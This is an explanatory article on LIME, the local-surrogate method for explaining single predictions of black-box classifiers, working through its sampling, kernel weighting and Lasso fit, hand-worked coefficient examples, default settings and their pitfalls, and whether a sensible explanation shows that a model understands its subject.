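# Local surrogate explanations of black-box classifiers (LIME) and what they show about whether a model understands

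## Classifiers, explanations after the fact, and two meanings of "understanding"

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a method for explaining single predictions of a machine-learning model. LIME makes many altered copies of one input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple model to the results. This local surrogate imitates the original model only near that input, and its weights serve as the explanation. People use such explanations to decide whether to act on a prediction and to find faults in a model. Some also take a sensible-looking explanation as a sign that the model understands its subject, which is a much bigger claim.

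### Classifiers, features and coefficients

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of several classes. It might label a comment "spam" or "legitimate", or a scan "tumour" or "no tumour". Developers train it on examples that are already labelled. Many classifiers return a probability for each class, and a threshold, often 0.5, turns the probability into a decision. The pieces of information a classifier receives are called features, such as the count of each word in a comment or the colour values of the pixels in a photograph.

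The online textbook chapter *LIME* gives the example of a classifier for YouTube comments that assigns "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)" a 0.99 probability of spam. The chapter lists five shortened versions of the comment. The two that keep "channel!" still get 0.99, while the three without it get 0.17, whichever other words remain.

The easiest kind of model to read is a linear one. It multiplies each feature by a fixed number, the feature's coefficient, and adds up the results:

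g(x) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂

Suppose x₁ is 1 when a comment contains "channel" and 0 when it does not, and x₂ is defined the same way for "visit". With b₀ = 0.1, b₁ = 0.6 and b₂ = 0.2, a comment with both words scores 0.9. Deleting "channel" lowers the score by 0.6, whatever else the comment contains.

A plain sum can go above 1 or below 0, so statisticians often prefer logistic regression for probabilities. It passes the sum s through the curve 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which keeps the output between 0 and 1. As the same textbook explains in *Logistic Regression*, a weight then no longer adds a fixed amount to the probability. With a constant of −2, a weight of 4 for "channel" and a weight of 1 for "visit", adding "visit" raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.27 when "channel" is missing, but only from 0.88 to 0.95 when it is present. LIME's surrogate is usually a plain linear model, so a reader can take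 its coefficients as amounts added to or subtracted from the output.

### Black boxes and post hoc explanations

A black-box classifier is one that people examine only through its inputs and outputs. Sometimes this is because a vendor keeps the internals secret. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper on financial regulation, cites a British survey in which half the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they use, because it comes from third parties. In other cases the internals are open to inspection but too large to follow, as in a neural network with billions of parameters. LIME treats every model as a black box, even a readable one. It is called "model-agnostic" because it needs only the ability to submit inputs and collect outputs.

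The alternative is a model that people can read directly. The usual example is a short decision tree, which sorts an input through a series of if-then questions. Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, notes that linear regressions and decision trees are often but not always interpretable, because no one can follow a model with too many features or a tree that is too deep. The spam classifier above is a decision tree so deep that the textbook treats it as a black box.

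A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate procedure produces after training, leaving the model as it was. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of the method and its variants, contrast this with "ante-hoc" approaches, which build a readable model from the start. Some post hoc methods are global and describe a model's behaviour over a whole dataset. LIME is local. (Terms in this field are slippery. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "explainability" for why a model gave an output and "interpretability" for how it works inside, and they point out that the US standards institute NIST has the two nearly the other way round.)

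The surrogate and the classifier are different objects, so the explanation can be wrong about the classifier. This risk does not arise when the coefficients shown are the ones used to make the decision. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, therefore argues for abandoning post hoc methods in high-stakes settings, because someone who challenges a LIME explanation challenges an approximation and leaves the system itself unexamined. Páez draws nearly the opposite lesson. Scientists learn much from idealised models that are false in detail, and an approximation of a black box may likewise help people understand something they could not follow otherwise. Which of them is right about a particular explanation depends a good deal on how closely the surrogate matches the classifier, which a user can measure.

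### Why high accuracy was not enough

The 2016 paper started from a practical problem. Developers usually judge a classifier on held-out data, labelled examples not used in training, and are tempted to deploy it if it scores well. But the held-out examples generally come from the same collection as the training examples and share its quirks.

Ribeiro and colleagues showed how badly held-out accuracy can mislead, using a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It got 94% of held-out posts right, but the explanation of one of its predictions gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words that have no connection with either class. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. To estimate performance on other data, they gathered 819 web pages for each class. The classifier got 57.3% of these right, where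 guessing would give 50%. They also trained a second version after removing many of the misleading features by hand. It scored lower on the held-out posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%), so choosing by held-out accuracy would have meant choosing the classifier that generalized worse.

The newsgroup posts are a case of dataset shift, where the data in use differ from the data in training. Data leakage, where the training and held-out data contain information that will be absent or useless later, has a similar effect. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the outcome. Reading raw examples does not reliably catch such faults. They mention an earlier experiment in which participants looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the newsgroup data without noticing what was wrong with the classifier. An explanation that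 lists "patient ID" among the most important features makes the fault easy to notice.

Ribeiro and colleagues then distinguished trusting a prediction from trusting a model. Trusting a prediction means being willing to act on it. When a doctor sees the prediction "flu" for a patient, a short list of weighted symptoms may help her decide, with sneezing and headache counting in favour and lack of fatigue against. Trusting a model means expecting it to behave well in future use, on patients nobody has seen yet. A single explanation is little evidence of that, because a good model can be wrong about one patient and a bad model can be right by luck. To help people judge a model, they proposed explaining a set of predictions, which an algorithm picks to cover the features that matter across many cases.

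Both decisions are different from feeling trust. Ribeiro and colleagues mention earlier findings that explanations made users more willing to accept film recommendations, but this would not be a benefit if the recommendations were poor. Páez adds that trust depends on a person's interests and willingness to take risks, so two people may decide differently after seeing the same explanation.

### Where local surrogates are in use

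LIME is now applied well beyond newsgroup posts. Knab and colleagues counted 21,343 papers citing it by January 2025, and they catalogue more than forty variants, with applications in healthcare, finance and manufacturing. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe its use in explaining credit decisions. They also report that guidance from the international body of insurance supervisors suggests insurers could pair complex models with tools such as LIME or Shapley values, while recognising the limits of both. LIME's main rival, SHAP, is based on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. Among British financial firms, SHAP and feature-importance scores are more common than LIME.

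Medical research shows a similar pattern. According to *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a 2026 study with cardiovascular clinicians, LIME is one of the three explanation methods that healthcare researchers apply most, more because it is popular than because of any systematic comparison. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found that only 40 of 213 studies used any explanation method. In *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data*, a review of studies on health and habits, 21 of the 22 studies that used an explanation method chose SHAP and one chose LIME. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* finds LIME useful for exploratory research but ill-suited to high-stakes clinical decisions, because repeating its random sampling can change the explanation for the same input.

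Researchers are also adapting the method to work with language models. *LIME-LLM* (2026) uses a language model to replace deleted words so that the altered texts stay fluent. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) removes whole sentences from a prompt, which typically has 15 to 24, and fits a surrogate to the changes in the language model's response.

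### Who understands what

In this literature, the word "understanding" covers two different questions. One is whether a person understands the model, meaning that they know what its output depends on and can predict what a changed input would do. The other is whether the model understands its subject, such as influenza, religion or the English language. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, discuss only human understanding and call the AI's own understanding "a separate question". Stuart (2025), in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, says that any account of scientific understanding should specify who understands (a person, a team, an algorithm) and what they understand.

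Ribeiro and colleagues built LIME to help people understand a model's predictions. By "explaining a prediction" they mean showing a person words or pictures that convey how the parts of an input relate to the model's output. A successful explanation does not establish whether the model itself understands anything. A person can completely understand the two-word linear scorer above without supposing that it understands spam. Conversely, a patient may have no idea how a doctor's brain arrives at a diagnosis and still have good reason to think that the doctor understands medicine. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) surveys the dispute over whether language models understand language and the situations it describes. A list of word weights does not settle that dispute, even if it is clear to the person reading it.

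Zhu and colleagues also distinguish understanding a phenomenon from understanding how an AI system produces outputs about it. The two are easy to confuse. A large coefficient on "headache", for example, is a fact about the classifier, not a medical finding about flu.

Loose wording makes it easier to confuse the two questions. Ribeiro and colleagues themselves write that highlighted patches of an image give an intuition as to "why the model would think that class may be present". This is harmless as shorthand, but taken literally it attributes thoughts to the model based on a few image patches.

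### Three claims of rising strength

A reader may draw any of three conclusions from an explanation, and each needs its own evidence. The weakest is that changing this part of the input changes the output. For the spam comment, the probability is 0.17 instead of 0.99 in every listed version without "channel!". Anyone who can run the classifier can check such a claim by changing the input and comparing the outputs. A LIME coefficient is less direct evidence, because it comes from a model fitted to the classifier's outputs on many altered copies, and the fit may be poor. The claim is also local, so it may not hold for the next comment.

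The claim that the model relies on the right features is stronger. The classifier cannot supply all the evidence for it, because "right" is a judgement about the task. Leonelli points out that post hoc methods identify the inputs that influenced a prediction but don't show whether the prediction agrees with what people know about the domain. In the newsgroup case, readers needed their own knowledge of religion to see that "Posting" and "Host" were bad grounds for a prediction. "Channel" is harder to judge. Spammers advertise their channels, so the word is a reasonable clue, but an admirer who writes "I love this channel" uses it too. Deciding whether it is a right feature would require an account of what makes a comment spam and a check of how the classifier labels many harmless comments that contain the word.

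The third and strongest claim is that the model understands its subject or intends something by its output. Even if the spam classifier did well on all the cases above, flagging the advertisements and sparing the admirers, we would not know whether it understands what an advertisement is or is trying to protect anyone from one. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) ties understanding to a mental model that supports robust competence, and warns that predictive success alone does not reveal it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) separates functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied and experiential kind that people have. It would also reserve "belief", "desire" and "intention" for carefully specified functional roles. Anyone who makes the third claim therefore has to say which sense they mean before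 looking for evidence. The evidence for functional understanding would be performance across many tasks, well beyond the neighbourhood of one input. Evidence of intention might instead include signs that a system keeps to a goal when the obvious route to it is closed.

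## How to produce a LIME explanation

*LIME*, a 2016 blog post by one of the method's inventors, uses the sentence "I hate this movie" as an example. The altered copies include "I hate movie", "I this movie" and "I hate". If the classifier's output changes mainly when "hate" is removed, "hate" gets a large coefficient.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) released a Python package for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME) that can produce an explanation with one line of code. The package uses default values for any settings the user leaves out, and some of these settings can change which parts of the input appear important.

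### Choosing the class and the parts

LIME explains the probability of one class at a time. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a neural network given a picture of a tree frog ranked "tree frog" first, then "pool table" and "balloon". The explanation for "tree frog" highlights mostly the frog's face. For "pool table", they point to the frog's hands and eyes, which look a bit like billiard balls on a green background. For "balloon", they point to a red heart in the picture.

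With only two classes, the choice of which class to explain changes only the signs of the weights. The two probabilities add up to 1, so whatever raises one lowers the other by the same amount. The setting is still easy to get wrong because, according to its documentation, the LIME package explains the class numbered 1 by default for text and tables, whichever class the classifier predicted.

The user then chooses an interpretable representation, which is a way of dividing the input into parts that a person could recognise, such as words or image patches. The classifier receives the input x in its own format, perhaps as thousands of colour values, while LIME also represents x as a short row of ones, x′, with one entry for each part. Every altered copy z has its own row z′, with 1 for each part that is still there and 0 for each part that is missing. The parts need not be the classifier's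 own features. Many text classifiers turn words into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a reader, but LIME can still explain their outputs in terms of words.

Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, point out that the representation determines what the explanation measures. If the parts are single words, the explanation measures how much the presence of each word matters and ignores word order. They suggest adding groups of neighbouring words as parts. If "not good" is a single part, the explanation shows how the phrase affects the output, but not what "not" contributes. For images, they report that patches that follow the objects in the picture, or that the user draws, usually work better than patches that software creates from colour and edges.

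The parts chosen for an explanation limit which model behaviour it can show. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned images "retro". Because sepia is a property of the whole picture, hiding one patch leaves the rest just as brown, and no patch is more responsible for the label than another. A map of important patches therefore cannot express the model's rule. A representation with a single two-valued feature, sepia or normal colours, would reveal the rule, but the user would have to suspect it before choosing that feature.

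### Sampling, querying and weighting

A text with 30 different words has more than a billion shortened versions, so LIME draws a few thousand at random. For each row z′, it builds the corresponding input z, submits it to the classifier and records f(z), the probability of the chosen class. The surrogate learns to predict these outputs. LIME doesn't use the correct label of the original input, so it explains wrong predictions the same way as right ones.

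Querying the classifier takes most of the computing time. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 samples to explain a prediction of a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees, here 1,000) in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction of Inception, a large image network of the time, took about ten minutes.

The samples do not all count equally. The surrogate only has to match the classifier near the original input, so each sample gets a weight that shrinks with its distance from that input:

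πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is a measure of distance and σ is the kernel width. A sample identical to the original has weight 1, and the weight falls towards 0 as distance grows. It is 0.37 at distance σ and 0.02 at twice that distance.

For text, D is normally the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two rows of numbers. The distance between the original text (a row of ones) and a copy with some words removed (a row with zeros for those words) is 1 minus the square root of the share of words that remain. A copy with half its words left is at distance 1 − √0.5, or about 0.29.

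### The objective and the fit

Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation as the solution of a minimisation problem:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here ξ(x) is the explanation of input x, and f is the classifier, written as a function that returns the probability of the chosen class. G is a family of models that people can read, such as linear models or short decision trees, and g is one of them. L measures how badly g imitates f on the samples, weighted by πₓ. Ω(g) measures how complicated g is, for instance by the depth of a tree. The "argmin" is the g that makes the sum of L and Ω(g) smallest. Without Ω, that g might be a linear model with hundreds of coefficients, which would imitate the classifier well but would be too complicated to be useful as an explanation.

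For linear surrogates, L is a weighted sum of squared errors:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

For each sample, LIME squares the difference between the classifier's output f(z) and the surrogate's output g(z′) and multiplies the result by the sample's weight. It then adds up these values over all the samples. The classifier takes the full altered input z, while the surrogate takes only z′, the row of ones and zeros that marks which parts are present. The surrogate's output is a constant plus the coefficients of those parts.

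Ribeiro and colleagues set Ω to zero if the surrogate has at most K nonzero coefficients and to infinity if it has more. The user picks K. The textbook chapter *LIME* notes that a low K makes the explanation easier to read, while a higher K can bring the surrogate closer to the classifier.

Finding the best K parts exactly would mean trying every combination, and there are 593,775 ways to choose 6 words out of 30. To avoid this search, Ribeiro and colleagues use the Lasso, a form of regression that penalizes coefficients according to their size. The procedure starts with a penalty heavy enough to make every coefficient zero, then gradually lowers it until K parts have nonzero coefficients. It then refits those K parts by weighted least squares without the penalty, which would leave their coefficients too small.

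By default, the LIME package now builds up the set of parts one at a time when K is 6 or less. For larger K, it fits a model with all the parts and keeps those with the largest weights. The final fit is a ridge regression, which adds a small penalty on squared coefficients. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, calculate that this penalty makes virtually no difference with thousands of samples and a wide kernel, so the result can be treated as a least-squares fit.

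LIME presents its explanation by colouring words in text, marking patches in images, or drawing a bar for each value range in tables. In an example from Knab and colleagues that uses the Titanic passenger list, a young woman's predicted survival is explained mainly by her sex and age. Because the surrogate is linear, a reader can also use its coefficients to estimate how changing the input would affect the prediction. The blog post *LIME* does this for a newsgroup post with a 0.57 probability of "atheism", in which "Host" has a coefficient of 0.14 and "NNTP" one of 0.12. Deleting both words should lower the probability to about 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31, which anyone with access to the classifier can test by running it on the shortened post.

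### A worked example with two words

A toy sentiment classifier is small enough to do the whole fit by hand. It receives the text "not good" and returns the probability that the text is positive. There are only four versions of the input:

| Text | "not" | "good" | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not good" | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| "good" | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| "not" | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| (empty) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

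The surrogate has a constant b₀, a coefficient b₁ for "not" and a coefficient b₂ for "good". With equal weights on all four rows, the task is to choose the three numbers so that this sum is as small as possible:

(0.2 − b₀ − b₁ − b₂)² + (0.9 − b₀ − b₂)² + (0.4 − b₀ − b₁)² + (0.5 − b₀)²

At the minimum, a small change in any of the three numbers no longer lowers the sum. Setting the three derivatives to zero gives three equations:

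4b₀ + 2b₁ + 2b₂ = 2.0

2b₀ + 2b₁ + b₂ = 0.6

2b₀ + b₁ + 2b₂ = 1.1

The right-hand sides of the three equations are, in order, the sum of all four outputs, the sum of the two with "not", and the sum of the two with "good". Doubling the second equation and subtracting the first gives 2b₁ = −0.8, so b₁ = −0.4. Doing the same with the third gives 2b₂ = 0.2, so b₂ = 0.1. The first equation then gives b₀ = (2.0 + 0.8 − 0.2)/4 = 0.65. The explanation therefore has an intercept of 0.65, a weight of −0.4 for "not", and a weight of +0.1 for "good".

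A quicker way to get the same coefficients is to subtract the mean output of the texts without a word from the mean output of the texts with it. For "not" this gives 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and for "good" it gives 0.55 − 0.45 = +0.1. Each coefficient is therefore the word's average effect over the other word being present or absent. Adding "good" to the empty text raises the output by 0.4, and adding it to "not" lowers the output by 0.2, which averages to +0.1. Despite its positive coefficient, "good" lowers the probability in "not good", since deleting it from that text raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.4.

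The actual LIME package samples inputs instead of listing them all, and it does not draw these four equally often. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) describes the procedure. LIME first picks how many words to delete, with every number from one to the size of the vocabulary equally likely, and then picks which words. With two words, about half the samples would be empty, a quarter would be "good" and a quarter would be "not". The full text "not good" would appear only once, as the original input that the package puts at the top of its list. The kernel would also weight these texts unequally. Because of the uneven sampling and weighting, the package would return somewhat different coefficients from the ones above.

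### Default settings for text, images and tables

The package has a separate version of LIME for each type of data. In the table below, d is the number of parts, and the kernel widths are values of ν, which replaces σ in the mathematical analyses. The kernel in those analyses is exp(−D²/2ν²), so σ² = 2ν².

| | Text | Images | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | Distinct words | Patches of similar colour | One value range per feature, out of four |
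| Meaning of 0 | The word is gone everywhere | The patch has a flat colour | The value lies in another range |
| Sampling | Random number of deletions, then random words | Each patch hidden with probability ½ | Random range for each feature, then a value inside it |
| Number of samples | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Distance | Cosine | Cosine | Euclidean |
| Kernel width ν | 0.25 | 0.25 | √(0.75d) |

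Deletion suits text because, as Sokol and Flach note, text classifiers accept inputs of any length, so a word can be removed completely. By default, LIME removes all occurrences of a word together, which is reasonable for a classifier that only counts words. For a classifier that uses word order, LIME has a setting that treats each position as a separate part and replaces removed words with the filler "UNKWORDZ".

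Drawing the number of deletions at random produces some texts that lack a word or two and others that have lost nearly everything, and the kernel favours the fuller ones. At the default width, a text that has lost a tenth of its words has a weight of 0.98. The weight falls to 0.50 when half are gone and to 0.02 when nine tenths are gone. (The package states this width as 25, because it multiplies cosine distances by 100.)

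For images, LIME works with patches called super-pixels because, as the textbook chapter *LIME* explains, randomly changing individual pixels would probably not change the prediction by much. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes the default procedure, which cuts a picture into about 100 patches with an algorithm called quickshift and then switches each patch on or off at random with equal probability. Each patch is therefore missing from about half the samples, which gives the fit plenty of examples with and without it, but a typical sample also lacks about half the picture.

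An image classifier needs a colour for every pixel, so LIME hides a patch by replacing its colours. In the 2016 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues turned hidden patches grey. The package instead fills each hidden patch with its own mean colour, which requires no decision from the user and keeps the sample close to the original, sometimes too close. Sokol and Flach took a photograph that a classifier labelled "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83% and hid every patch but one. The probability was still 77% when they used mean colours, but dropped to 9% when they used black. The mean colours had left faint outlines between the patches, which were apparently enough for the classifier to recognise the dog.

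Black is also a problematic replacement colour, because the classifier may associate it with a class. No colour works for every image. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) tests eight ways to choose the colour, including black, the mean of the whole image and the mean of the neighbouring patches. On a photograph of a plaster (class "band-aid"), none of the eight made the plaster the most important patch. LIME tends to miss a patch when the new colour resembles the old one, or when the patch's outline still reveals what was in it. The paper's method, LILI, which creates photorealistic replacements, did pick out the plaster. A user of standard LIME can at least run it with two or three different colours and check whether the explanation changes.

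Tables need a different kind of part, since a number such as an age or an income is never absent. LIME divides the values of each numeric feature into four ranges, each containing a quarter of the training data. A part is present when a sample's value lies in the same range as the original value. Sokol and Flach point out that people think in terms such as "high sugar content", not "70 g of sugar per 100 g". If only the exact value counted as present, 71 g would count as absent, just like 0 g or 100 g. For categories such as occupation, where values can match exactly, LIME uses the exact value and draws new values according to their frequency in the training data.

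To create a sample, LIME picks one of the four ranges for each numerical feature with equal probability, then draws a value inside that range from a bell curve whose mean and spread come from the training data. The samples therefore cover the whole dataset instead of clustering around the original input. The textbook chapter *LIME* calls this problematic for a method that is supposed to be local, but notes that it makes some samples more likely to get a different prediction from the original, so the surrogate has differing predictions to learn from. LIME also draws each feature separately, ignoring correlations between features in real data. From a table of patients, it could generate a six-year-old who weighs 110 kilograms and use the classifier's output for that patient to fit the surrogate, as it would for any other sample.

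The kernel for tables is wide. D² is the number of features that have left their original range, so at the default width even a sample in which every feature has changed keeps a weight of exp(−1/1.5), or 0.51. (The package's documentation gives the width as 0.75√d, which is slightly narrower and makes this weight 0.41.) Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) show in *Explaining the Explainer* that a very narrow kernel would fail, because only samples in exactly the same ranges as the input would carry weight. These samples are all rows of ones, so the surrogate would return a constant. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg therefore recommend large widths and consider the default satisfactory, although changing the width can reverse the sign of a coefficient. They also prove that the coefficients converge to fixed values as the number of samples grows, which is the main argument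 for using 5,000 or more.

### What a coefficient measures

A coefficient for a table is easy to misread as the effect of raising a feature. Garreau and von Luxburg derived what it measures when the kernel is very wide and there are many samples:

βⱼ = p/(p − 1) × (mean output when feature j stays in its range − overall mean output)

βⱼ is the coefficient of feature j, and p is the number of ranges, normally 4. Both means are averages of the classifier's output over LIME's samples. The first covers only the samples in which feature j lies in the same range as in the original input, whatever the other features are doing.

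Suppose a classifier predicts whether a bank will approve a loan, and the samples in four income ranges, from lowest to highest, have mean approval probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The overall mean is 0.4. For an applicant in the highest range, the coefficient of income is 4/3 × (0.7 − 0.4) = 0.4. This equals the difference between that range's mean and the mean of the other three ranges, 0.7 − 0.3. The factor p/(p − 1), here 4/3, turns a comparison with the overall mean into a comparison with the other ranges.

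For an applicant in the second-lowest income range, the income coefficient for the same classifier is 4/3 × (0.3 − 0.4) = −0.13. It is negative because approval is less likely in this range than in the other ranges on average. A higher income would still help the applicant, since approval becomes more likely with every step up in income.

The number of ranges also affects the coefficient. If the user asks for five ranges and the means are 0.1, 0.25, 0.4, 0.55 and 0.7, an applicant in the middle range gets a coefficient of exactly zero, although the classifier relies on income as much as before. Garreau and von Luxburg produced this effect with a linear model of ten features and an input near the centre of the data. The coefficients were clearly different from zero with four ranges per feature, but all dropped to nearly zero with five.

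The formula uses only the ranges that the original input's values fall into, not the exact values. Two applicants in the same ranges for all features therefore get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the classifier gives them different probabilities.

Garreau and von Luxburg also found reassuring properties. If the classifier ignores a feature, LIME gives that feature a coefficient of zero, up to sampling noise. If the classifier is linear, each LIME coefficient is proportional to the classifier's coefficient for that feature. The factor depends on the ranges, so it can be zero, as in the example above. For text, Mardaoui and Garreau proved that when the classifier is linear, a word's LIME coefficient is roughly the classifier's weight for the word times the word's value in that text.

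For images, Garreau and Mardaoui derived the same formula with p equal to 2, since a patch has only two states. The two-word example also fits. The mean output with "not" is 0.3 and the overall mean is 0.5, so the formula gives 2 × (0.3 − 0.5) = −0.4.

They also applied LIME to a very simple image model, which outputs 1 if all the pixels of a certain shape are bright and 0 otherwise. When the shape extends over several patches that turn dark when hidden, each extra patch halves the coefficient LIME gives to every one of them. The coefficient is about 1 for a single patch but about 0.06 for each of five patches, even though hiding any one of the five in the original image would change the output from 1 to 0.

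## How the neighbourhood and random sampling change the explanation

In the worked example, "good" got a coefficient of +0.1 in the text "not good". The same classifier, with the same four outputs, can also give "good" a coefficient of 0 or −0.1 if the fit weights the four texts differently. A LIME explanation depends on the classifier, the choice of parts, the kernel width, the kind of perturbed samples, and which samples LIME happens to draw. It helps to test the last three separately, because drawing more samples reduces only the effect of chance.

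### Kernel width

The worked example gave all four texts equal weight, as an infinitely wide kernel would. Suppose instead that each deleted word multiplies a text's weight by a number q between 0 and 1. "Not good" then has weight 1, "good" and "not" each have weight q, and the empty text has weight q². The kernel for tables follows this rule exactly, with q = exp(−1/2ν²), because D² counts the features that have left their range. The text kernel doesn't multiply the weight by the same factor for each deletion, but it also gives more weight to texts with fewer deleted words.

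The coefficient of "good" is still the mean output with the word minus the mean output without it, except that both means are now weighted:

with "good": (0.2 + 0.9q)/(1 + q)

without "good": (0.4q + 0.5q²)/(q + q²) = (0.4 + 0.5q)/(1 + q)

coefficient of "good": (−0.2 + 0.4q)/(1 + q)

Adding "good" changes the classifier's output by −0.2 when the text is "not" and by 0.4 when the text is empty. The coefficient is a weighted average of these two effects, and q determines the weight of the second. The same calculation for "not" gives (−0.7 − 0.1q)/(1 + q).

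| q | Coefficient of "not" | Coefficient of "good" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| close to 0 | −0.7 | −0.2 |

The sign of "good" changes because its effect depends on whether "not" is present. If the effect were the same in both cases, q would drop out of the formula. Garreau and von Luxburg prove the corresponding result for tabular data: when the classifier is linear, the kernel width does not affect the coefficients, apart from sampling noise. Their formulas imply the same for any classifier that sums a separate contribution from each feature. So if a coefficient for a word or value range changes sign as the kernel widens, and sampling noise is not the cause, the feature's effect must depend on other features.

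Such reversals also occur with trained models. Garreau and von Luxburg trained a flexible nonlinear model on measurements of wines and ran LIME 100 times at each of several widths. Of the four coefficients they plotted, one was negative at some widths and positive at others. In a text example, Mardaoui and Garreau found that the word "came" had a negative coefficient when ν was about 0.1 and a positive one when ν was above 0.2. The default is 0.25, and they know of no principled way to choose ν. These are individual examples, so it remains unclear how common reversals are.

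### What very narrow and very wide kernels measure

As q approaches 0, each coefficient approaches the word's leave-one-out effect, which is the output for the full text minus the output with only that word deleted. In "not good", this effect is 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2 for "good" and 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7 for "not".

With equal weights, the coefficients are Banzhaf values, which John Banzhaf introduced in the 1960s to measure power in voting systems. The Banzhaf value of a part is the average change in output from adding it, over every combination of the other parts:

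φᵢ = (1/2ᵈ⁻¹) × Σ [f(S and i) − f(S)]

Here d is the number of parts, and S runs through all combinations of the parts other than i. For "good", this gives (−0.2 + 0.4)/2 = +0.1. Shapley values, which SHAP uses, are a similar average but give each size of combination the same total weight. Banzhaf values give each combination the same weight, so combinations with about half the parts get most of the total weight.

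Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, relate LIME to these two limits. The result for wide kernels follows from an existing theorem, while they support the result for narrow kernels with an argument and a numerical check but no proof. They also calculate that LIME's default widths give almost the same coefficients as Banzhaf values when there are 10 to 25 parts. The calculation counts every combination once. This suits images, because LIME hides each patch with probability ½, but it is less reliable for text, because LIME's text sampler does not draw all combinations equally often. For text, they also use the package's width of 25 but omit the package's step of multiplying distances by 100, which makes the kernel look much flatter than it is.

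In practice, LIME has trouble reaching the narrow limit. For a table with six features and four ranges each, only about one sample in 4,096 keeps all six features in their original ranges, and about 18 in 4,096 change exactly one. A very narrow kernel therefore has only about two dozen of 5,000 samples to use. The ridge penalty is also no longer negligible when nearly all the weights are tiny. *OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) shows with a one-feature example that the penalty then dominates the fit and pulls the coefficient towards zero. This probably explains why the coefficients in Garreau and von Luxburg's plots fall to zero at very small widths instead of settling at the leave-one-out effects.

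The two limits measure different things, so neither is the "true" explanation. Someone who wants to know what would happen without the word "good" needs its leave-one-out effect. But leave-one-out effects miss redundancy. If a classifier returns 0.9 when a review contains "great" or "excellent" and 0.1 otherwise, deleting either word from a review that has both changes nothing. Both leave-one-out effects are therefore zero, while the words' Banzhaf values are 0.4 each.

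The limits also differ in how much they amplify small changes in the classifier's outputs. Lin and colleagues treat the outputs for all 2ᵈ combinations as one list and calculate how far the explanation can move when the list moves by a given Euclidean distance. With ten parts, Banzhaf values can move by at most 1/16 of that distance, and leave-one-out effects by up to 3.3 times that distance. These are the lowest and highest figures for a broad family of methods that average a part's effects. Banzhaf values move less because averaging over many combinations cancels small errors, while a leave-one-out effect depends on only two outputs. If each output can instead shift by up to a fixed amount, Lin and colleagues' worst-case bound is the same for both methods.

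### Unrealistic samples

LIME samples each feature of a table separately, so its samples ignore correlations between features. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measured the effect of independent sampling in breast tumour data, where a cell's radius and perimeter have a correlation of 0.998. When Burger added independent random noise to both features, 66% of the samples were unusual, meaning that they lay further from real cases than 90% of held-out real cases did. With noise that preserved the correlation, 12% were unusual. For radius and texture, which have a correlation of only 0.31, both kinds of noise gave about 7%.

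Noise that preserves the correlations between features can still produce impossible values. In another experiment, Burger used five numerical features from the Adult dataset of US census records: age, education, capital gain, capital loss and weekly working hours. With Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, 72.9% of the samples broke physical constraints when the noise was independent for each feature, and 73.2% did when it preserved the correlations. Most violations were negative capital gains or losses. If a person has zero for both, symmetric noise makes each value negative half the time, so with independent noise at least one is negative in 75% of samples. Resampling real records from the 150 nearest people produced no violations.

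In a further experiment by Burger, LIME's own sampler broke physical constraints in only 0.2% of samples. But that experiment used a different set of six features, four of them categories such as occupation, and left out capital gains and losses. The gap between 73% and 0.2% therefore reflects the choice of features more than the quality of LIME's sampler. A test of distance from real records classed 36% of LIME's samples as unusual, compared with 10% of held-out real people. Burger had also switched off LIME's division of numbers into ranges. With the default ranges, LIME draws every number from between the lowest and highest values in the training data, so it could not produce a negative capital gain, though it could still produce implausible combinations of values.

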